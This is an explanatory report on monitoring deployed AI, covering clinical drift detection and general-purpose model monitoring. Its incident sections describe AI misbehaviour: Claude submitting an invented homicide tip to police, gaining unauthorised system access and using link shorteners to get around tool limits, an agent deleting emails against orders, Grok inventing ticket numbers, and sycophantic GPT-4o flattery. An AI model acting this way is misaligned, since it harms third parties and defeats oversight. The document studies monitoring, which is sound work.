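A single T can still be wrong for rare diseases, because models are often too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that calibrates each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. MOVAL was tested in 6,572 settings across six tasks. It reduced the error of the estimates by 43% in real-world classification tasks and by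 more than half in tasks that involve outlining objects in an image.

Li and colleagues focused on changes in how images are made, such as a hospital buying a different scanner. Their method still relies on old cases with known answers, so it cannot be expected to detect when the right answer for the same input changes. If a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, a model can remain just as confident in answers that are now wrong.

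Another estimate uses disagreement between models. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that generates many slightly different versions of a model's final layer and measures how often their answers differ from the model's own. D3M raises an alarm when disagreement is higher than almost all the levels found in normal data. With batches of 50 lymph node images from a different hospital, it detected the model's decline 99% of the time. With batches of 50 heart patients, it detected the decline 69% of the time, and with batches of 10, 38% of the time. The heart results also varied widely between runs.

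### Drift alarms and real declines in clinical AI

Drift alarms are a poor guide to whether a clinical model has become less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, and tested it on each later half-year. The model's performance hardly changed, even though the patients' data did. The monitoring method D3M gave few false alarms, fewer than some of the methods the researchers compared it with. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, its performance dropped clearly and every method gave an alarm.

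Studies of medical images reached a similar conclusion. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that a large change in a slide's appearance, for example from a different scanner or stain, did not necessarily affect how well a model classified tumours. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-rays, concluded that reliably detecting a change does not show that it is harmful.

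An alarm can also reveal a real fault that happens to do little damage. Clalit, an Israeli health provider, monitors the inputs to a model that predicts which chronically ill patients will need hospital care. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), the monitor detected a shift in LDH blood test values. The paper notes that the same kind of change in a more important input could have affected the predictions.

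Monitoring results can depend heavily on the choice of statistic. One example is the risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million people to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) compared the performance of scores from 2016 and 2020, counting the highest-scoring tenth of patients as high-risk.

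| Measure | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who were hospitalised or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Healthy outcomes wrongly predicted as high-risk | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| All patients who were hospitalised or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |

The change produced about 18,000 extra false positives, but a chart of overall accuracy would have been flat. Nineteen inputs also changed markedly, mostly when the COVID-19 pandemic began, so an input monitor would probably have raised an alarm at about the right time. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without those inputs, performance fell just as much, so the inputs do not seem to have caused the decline.

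The share of correct warnings probably fell mostly because hospitalisations and deaths became less common. The score caught about 48% of these outcomes in both years. If it flagged a tenth of patients each year, the fall in the outcome rate from 3.8% to 3.0% would alone reduce the share of correct warnings to about 14.4%. Raising the threshold might therefore have helped more than retraining.

The best evidence that drift monitoring can help comes from *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, which used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A monitor with no access to ground truth detected changes in patients' demographics, in where they were admitted from and in important laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor detected drift significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic. Because the study used past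 records, it does not show whether hospital staff would have responded to the alarms in time.

Dolin and colleagues propose that a hospital respond to an alarm by testing the model's performance rather than assuming it has declined. They also suggest testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, since even a trivial change can be statistically significant in a large enough sample. A small random audit should continue even when there are no alarms, because the correct answers may change while the inputs still look normal.

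### How many hospitals monitor their models

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they evaluate or monitor it after introducing it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. Of these, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% had done so for all or most. A further 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that said they had done so for none.

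These figures probably overstate how much monitoring takes place. Only 51% of hospitals answered the survey, usually through their chief information officer, and a hospital that had run a single evaluation could give the same answer as one that ran weekly audits. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 74% named more than one group as accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. These groups can share the work, but each may assume that another will respond to an alarm.

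*Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) reports that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger hospital groups or had built their own models. The study's researchers suggested that other hospitals may skip it because of cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, or a belief that nobody requires it.

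Public documents contain little evidence that developers fill this gap. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of traceability, such as logging or continuous evaluation, in 43 of 519 FDA device summaries (8.3%). Including the 586 excluded summaries, which had no relevant evidence, would reduce the share to 3.9%. Developers may monitor their devices without mentioning it in these summaries, but a hospital that relies on the summaries cannot tell whether they do.

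### Alarm fatigue and cost

Staff who receive too many alarms may stop responding to them. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts, including prompts from colonoscopy software, as the alerts repeat. A monitor's alarms often go to engineers or managers, but they could easily react the same way. The Mayo laboratory's monitor gave about one alert a week, which is manageable, but a hospital with 50 such monitors would receive about 50 a week.

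A hospital can reduce the burden by requiring several unusual results before it declares drift, as the Mayo laboratory does, or by raising the threshold of a CUSUM chart, though both slow detection. The hospital can also send minor alerts to a weekly review and interrupt staff only for evidence of serious harm.

The burden of manual checks is a more difficult objection for small clinics. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) calls the time and expertise they require "prohibitive" and notes that radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results as they work. A clinic with 40 cases a week would need more than nine weeks to collect 380 checks, even if it checked every case.

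Clinics that use the same model could share a monitoring service. If ten clinics each check five cases a week, together they will detect a rise from 5% to 8% in about eight weeks. But if only one clinic has the problem, the combined rate rises only to 5.3%, and detecting that takes about 33,000 checks, or more than 12 years. A shared service works well for a faulty software update that affects everyone, but each clinic still needs its own test when it changes a laboratory supplier or scanner. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, and suggests a role for the association's network of hospital registries.

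Language models could also do some of the checking by comparing a system's answers with radiologists' written reports. This would make it practical to check large samples, but the models can make mistakes too, and they may miss the same cases as the radiologists.

### Privacy and unchecked monitors

A useful log can contain sensitive details about thousands of patients, but some monitoring needs much less. A PSI chart for age needs only the number of patients in each age group, and D3M does not need the original training data once the model is in use. Auditors need full records only for the cases they check. However, a hospital that keeps only totals cannot later find out why a particular patient received a low score. It could restrict access to full records, keep them long enough to learn the outcomes and investigate alarms, and then delete them.

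Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. A broken data connection may produce a flat chart that looks normal, and a language model that checks answers may become less reliable after an update. The Mayo laboratory's daily test file would reveal some software faults, but not a badly chosen threshold. A deployer can test the whole monitor by running it on a copy of last month's data altered in a known way, then checking whether the alarm goes off and the responsible person responds.

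*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes having clinicians check random samples of an AI judge's assessments and using a CUSUM chart to track how often they disagree with the judge. For example, clinicians might find that more AI-written medical notes lack follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay the same. More disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the judge has become worse, since the patients or the system it assesses may have changed.

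### Approval that expires

A hospital could make its approval of every model expire after a fixed period, such as a year, unless somebody re-evaluates the model. This would prompt a re-evaluation even if no alarm had gone off and nobody suspected a problem. With a one-year limit, the organisations that kept using the first version of Epic's sepsis model would have had to decide every year whether to keep it, and on what evidence.

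According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, some models will probably need to be replaced because their performance declines beyond repair, a better model appears or medical practice changes.

An expiry date could also cause harm if a busy committee misses the deadline and a useful tool stops. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that disabling a system that blocks unsafe outputs or directs urgent cases may remove a safeguard, so staff should first check that the fallback works. A hospital could give several months' notice and allow one short extension.

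Staff might also renew every approval without a proper check. To make this harder, the hospital could require them to record, with each renewal, the number of cases checked, the error rate for each important group of patients and who made the decision. The hospital would also have to record when and why it let an approval lapse, which would prevent the unexplained abandonment that left so few traces in earlier health IT projects.

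## Monitoring general-purpose models and agents in use

Developers of general-purpose models often have no correct answer to check outputs against, because people ask chatbots for poems, legal advice, computer code and comfort. They therefore depend heavily on indirect evidence, such as complaints from users. A hospital that monitors a sepsis model, by contrast, can eventually learn which patients had sepsis.

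### Why open-ended systems are harder to monitor

A random audit works if experts can mark each answer right or wrong. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job and start a business. One expert might call a cautious reply sensible and another might call it unhelpful. If experts disagree about one reply in ten, their disagreements could easily hide a rise in bad replies from 5% to 8%.

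Responsibility is also divided, because one developer may supply a model to thousands of deployers, which add their own instructions, documents and tools. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, the fault could lie in the model, the shop's instructions or an outdated document. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and application makers, so nobody sees them all. Ten deployers might each get two complaints and ignore them, and the developer would never hear about the 20 complaints it would have recognised as a pattern.

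People often tell chatbots private things about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so a developer that respects their privacy may be unable to read the exchange in which something went wrong. Removing names helps, but a reader may still be able to work out who wrote a message.

The models also change often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A small weekly audit can take months to detect a decline, and by then the developer may have replaced the version that caused it. Large developers can check far more answers, but after each update they still have to decide whether the old baseline applies.

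### Layers of monitoring

Developers usually combine several kinds of monitoring.

| Layer | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Fast models check requests, answers or actions, and can block them | Faults that nobody trained them to recognise |
| Later review of logs | Slower models, and sometimes people, search stored conversations | Logs that the search leaves out |
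| User reports | Users complain or rate answers | Faults that users do not notice, or like |
| Outside researchers | They test the model or collect examples that users publish | Private conversations and the total amount of use |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier designed to detect when a model tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Slower reviews can use more computing power on each case, but they may find a harmful action only after its effects have spread. Every layer of monitoring also produces false alarms, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that checking them takes more work as the system grows.

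Automated monitors miss many of the problems that companies eventually record. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues found that people, not monitors, had reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The remaining 61.7% probably overstates the share of faults that monitors detect, because it leaves out faults that neither people nor monitors found. If there were 500 such faults for every 1,000 recorded incidents, monitors would have detected 617 out of 1,500, or 41%. Cloud services also have outages and slowdowns, which are usually easier for monitors to detect than bad answers.

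### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and reinforced negative emotions.

The first warning came before the release, when some of the experienced OpenAI staff who talk to each new model at length felt that this one was slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, or excessive agreement.

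The other evidence looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings and behaviour of a small group of users who had the update with those of other users. The users with the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. An A/B test that used the same kind of rating was unlikely to reveal the problem.

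OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the fault lasted about five days.

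This was quick, probably because the flattery was obvious and reached a huge number of people at once. A model that became slightly more willing to agree with mistaken medical beliefs might have attracted much less attention.

OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns like these, even if the figures look good. But a tester's unease is vague, and OpenAI's account does not include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. An objection is weak evidence if testers object to half of all updates, but it justifies delaying the release if they object to only one in 20. A developer could check how reliable these objections are by recording testers' impressions before each release and comparing them with later complaints.

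### Faults that users of Claude noticed first

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company at first found these complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

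The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. The first bug appeared on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change to the servers. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced that it had found the causes and put fixes or workarounds in place, according to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

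Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also had few examples to study because privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback.

A small fault can easily go unnoticed in a company's total number of complaints. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and users complain about 1% of them, or 10,000. A bug affects 8,000 conversations (0.8%) and makes users complain about an extra 10% of those. That adds 800 complaints, a rise of 8%, which nobody would notice if the daily total often varies by 10%. If the bug spread to 16% of conversations, it would add 16,000 complaints and more than double the total.

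If the company instead counted complaints separately for each group of servers, the faulty group's complaint rate would be 11% on the first day, against 1% elsewhere. But the company would have to think of making that comparison.

Another wave of complaints came seven months later, about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in March and April 2026.

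| Change | Effect | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning | Answers seemed less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days |
| Anthropic told the model to write less | Coding quality fell | 16 to 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Monitoring had measured the decline, but the company wrongly judged that users would prefer the trade-off.

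The bug was much harder to find because it affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it difficult for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. It passed code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and internal use by Anthropic's employees. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. The company has since promised to run broad evaluations for every such change, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the same version as customers.

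Anthropic thanked the users who had sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Many users were unhappy with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and others felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints. Complaints can be misleading, since people who have read that a model is getting worse may start to notice mistakes they used to overlook. But in both cases users noticed real faults before Anthropic's evaluations detected them.

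### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a real website to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an actual unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out.

The model filled in a form on the page and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

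Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days. The police system treated it as spam, and no detective investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it publicly on 9 October. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The test probably showed no sign of trouble, because the model had completed a task without crashing. A police officer who read the tip would more likely have suspected a dishonest witness than an AI system, so the failure could have gone unrecorded because nobody traced the tip to the model.

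The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also used a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detected such actions.

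Anthropic had already been searching its logs for more serious cases. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The company found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did.

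That search left out some relevant transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered the gap in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic had not noticed until it needed to show its records to an outsider.

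Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Reviewing them at one minute each would take a person about 77 working years, so a developer has little choice but to use AI for this work. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The police tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published that result. The two are consistent, because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe. But someone searching for break-ins could easily miss a politely worded form.

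### Transcripts that users post online

Outside researchers, who can't search a company's logs, can collect conversations that users publish. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used this method to look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a system's developer or deployer intends. They also counted behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert, and called the whole group "scheming-related".

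The researchers collected posts from the social network X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They then narrowed the collection in three steps:

1. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. The researchers told it to keep doubtful ones.
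2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence for which an ordinary mistake was a less likely explanation.
3. The researchers merged posts about the same event, using software and some manual checks.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 183,420 |
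| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, xAI's chatbot Grok spent months inventing ticket numbers and review queues for a user's suggested edits. In the highest-scoring case, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used software package.

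Most of the evidence was weaker than this. About three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored exactly 5, and most of the harm was minor or reversible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some screenshots may be fake and that scheming is often hard to distinguish from a failure to follow instructions.

The scoring is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with two human experts, but the comparison covered only 52 posts. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 0.2% of the other posts that passed the first filter, it would produce about 365 false reports. A test on 52 posts would probably not reveal an error that rare.

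Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The researchers reasonably conclude that more discussion of the subject does not fully explain the increase.

The higher count still does not show that models had become more likely to scheme. Several companies released more capable agents during those five months, and people may have used agents much more. If agent use grew by a factor of 2.5 and users became twice as likely to post good evidence, the count would increase fivefold even if the models' behavior did not change. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list both explanations and note that calculating a rate would require the total number of interactions, which they did not have.

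The method can also reveal a new kind of failure within minutes, whereas incident databases may take weeks or months to add a case. It found many cases that the AI Incident Database lacked, since few of them would interest a journalist. But it misses people who don't use X, employees who can't share their work, and users who never realise that an agent deceived them. The true number of such events is almost certainly higher than 698, but nobody outside the AI companies can tell by how much.

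### Judging a developer's monitoring from outside

Developers control most of the evidence about how well they monitor their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the company's own models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

Anthropic's case depends on more than monitoring. The company argued that its models probably could not do much harm in secret, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. It also listed weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

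METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

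The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, outsiders who read only the public version would have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

The reviewers' own view was also limited, because they relied entirely on the internal report and could not check the monitors or logs themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or veto publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request. Still, if a company vetoed a review, the public could remain unaware of it, as with the unpublished evaluations of health IT. Announcing each review in advance, as researchers do when they register a trial, would reduce that risk.

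METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether it mattered to the findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review had a different subject, so it does not establish how good Anthropic's monitoring is.

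Developers can also miss problems in their own monitoring. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic disclosed in August that a problem with one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and this changed its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, since an outsider would have had little chance of discovering the problem.

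A reviewer with enough access could test a monitor by adding artificial examples of misconduct to the logs and counting how many the monitor finds. Suppose it finds 70 of 100 artificial cases and 14 real ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to detect, there were about 20 real cases (14 ÷ 0.7), and the monitor missed about six. The total would be higher if the artificial cases were easier to find, which is likely when the people who write them can imagine only the kinds of misconduct they already know.

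## Staff distrust as a warning signal

Staff who use a system every day may stop relying on it before any monitor raises an alarm. Even if they are afraid to report a fault or see no point in it, their behaviour can reveal their doubts. A distrust signal is anything staff do or say that suggests they no longer rely on a system. One example is an override, a decision to act against the system's recommendation.

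### Signals and their other meanings

A deployer can measure at least six signals, several of them from records it already keeps.

| Signal | How to measure it | What it could mean besides a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Divide the decisions that went against the system by all its recommendations | Staff have information that the system lacks, or a good reason to set its advice aside |
| Time spent on an output | Log the time between the output appearing and the decision | A hard case, an interruption or a slow computer |
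| Workarounds | Watch people work, and look for private spreadsheets or invented entries | Awkward software or poor training |
| Disuse | Find the share of suitable cases in which staff did not open the tool | Staff are too busy, or do not know about the tool |
| Complaints | Count them per 1,000 uses, by site and subject | Bad publicity or an unpopular redesign |
| Anonymous surveys | Ask the same questions every few months, and record how many people answer | Anger at managers, or replies mostly from people with strong opinions |

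An override rate close to zero is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a tool is excellent or that staff click "accept" without reading. The time staff take to respond can help distinguish the two, since a nurse who accepts half a page of advice in two seconds has not read it.

Logs can show how often staff use a tool but rarely why they avoid it. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* therefore combined eight months of consultation logs from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, with information from 42 staff members.

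When and where overrides change can also help identify the cause. If overrides jump in one ward on the day its laboratory changes supplier, a fault in the data is likely. A slow rise across the whole hospital could just as easily come from staff turnover.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores most calls from 1 to 20, using records such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare services. If any child scores 18 or above for risk of removal from home, the tool flags the call for mandatory investigation. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to override the flag.

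The county later discovered that a software glitch had given workers some wrong scores. Database searches had returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so part of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the glitch to test whether workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones, since it would have been unethical to give workers wrong scores as an experiment.

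The researchers calculated the correct score for each call and compared it with the score the worker saw. They excluded calls the county had to investigate by law and calls about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 calls. If workers had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated calls with similar displayed scores at the same rate, whether the scores were right or wrong.

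| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |
| All calls flagged for mandatory investigation | 66% |
| Calls flagged by mistake | 57% |

The extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. When a call should have had a flag, workers were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

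The workers did make some use of the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved a flag, up from 58%, while the overall share investigated stayed at around 45%.

The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, workers treated overestimated scores much like correct ones. A longer study with the same title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) analysed a slightly different set of calls and found only 41 flagged by mistake. With so few calls, a rate of 57% could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%, so it may not differ from the 66% for all flagged calls. The study also found hints that mistaken flags led workers to investigate families who did not need services.

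Even the stronger result has several limits. The glitch did not affect calls at random, so families with underestimated scores may have been at higher risk in ways that the corrected score also missed. Most of the errors were small. The county learned whether a family needed services only if it investigated. The workers could look up the original records, and many had made these decisions before the tool existed. Newer staff, or staff who see only a score, might do worse.

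The workers corrected individual decisions, apparently without recognising the underlying glitch. The tool did not display any of its inputs, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have detected the problem if it had. A supervisor who reviewed the low-scoring calls that workers had investigated anyway might also have noticed the missing data.

### How closely overrides follow errors

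The override rate depends on the share of outputs that are wrong (e), the share of wrong outputs that staff override (w), and the share of right outputs that they override (r).

override rate = e × w + (1 − e) × r

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a week, and staff override 50% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the override rate is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.15, or 16.8%. If the share of wrong recommendations rises to 15%, the override rate rises to 20.3%, or about 35 more overrides a week. Chance seldom moves the weekly rate by more than 2.4 points, so the deployer could notice the change within a week.

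The table compares this with staff who override only 20% of wrong outputs. The last column uses the same formula as for a random audit.

| Share of wrong outputs overridden | Override rate at 5% errors | Override rate at 15% errors | Rise | Decisions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 20.3% | 3.5 points | About 740 |
| 20% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 0.5 points | About 32,000 |

At 1,000 decisions a week, the smaller rise would take more than seven months to detect. By then the system would have made about 3,200 extra errors.

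When the error rate rises, the override rate rises by that increase multiplied by w − r, the gap between the share of wrong outputs that staff override and the share of right ones. The signal therefore depends on how well staff can tell wrong outputs from right ones, not on how often they override. In Allegheny County, workers overrode 43% of mistaken flags and 34% of all flags. With a gap of about nine points, a ten-point rise in mistaken flags would add less than one point to the override rate.

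### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and ignored alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, pilots in highly automated cockpits may rely on the instruments' warnings and stop looking for problems themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research indicating that complex tasks and time pressure may increase this tendency. Hospital staff could therefore override a prediction tool less often during a busy winter, even as the tool gets worse.

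Penda Health's clinicians may have accepted bad advice more readily than good advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They found harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. But clinicians changed only 38% of all notes, although 99% of the tool's treatment guidance followed local guidelines. Some of the unchanged notes probably needed no change, so the comparison is rough. If the pattern is real, more harmful advice would lower the override rate.

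Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a system after seeing it make a mistake. People may prefer human judgement even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. For example, a nurse who remembers one case that a tool badly missed might override the tool even though it is right more often than the nurse is. This distrust could also last for months after the developer fixes the fault.

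Staff may also disregard a score because it gives them little information. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If a tool started giving more mid-range scores, staff would disregard more of its output even if every score was correct. Comparing overrides among cases with similar scores would avoid mistaking this change for a warning sign.

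Staff can also dismiss alerts out of habit, without judging them. During tests of a newer version of Penda's tool, acknowledging one alert triggered another check before the clinician had finished typing, which could lead to a cycle of inappropriate pop-ups. Engineers found and fixed this before the tool went into general use.

### Penda Health's trials in Nairobi

Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and marks each stage green, yellow or red. A red warning appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

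*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the decision support tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the software recorded its warnings but did not display them. Penda then measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved.

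At first this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so displaying the warnings had made little difference. Penda reviewed the warnings and found them generally good. It watched clinicians at work and learned that the software was often too slow. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when it was too late to act on a warning.

Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among the others. But clinicians who know managers are comparing them may change their notes just to clear a warning, which would make this rate a poorer measure of trust.

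Independent physicians rated 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The ratings can also be used to check whether the unresolved warnings were right. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment and 34% of those that ended green. But for warnings about which tests to order, the figures were 29% and 31%, so a red warning was no sign of an error. Clinicians who ignored those warnings may have had good reason to, although there were few of them.

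Penda collected several other signals:

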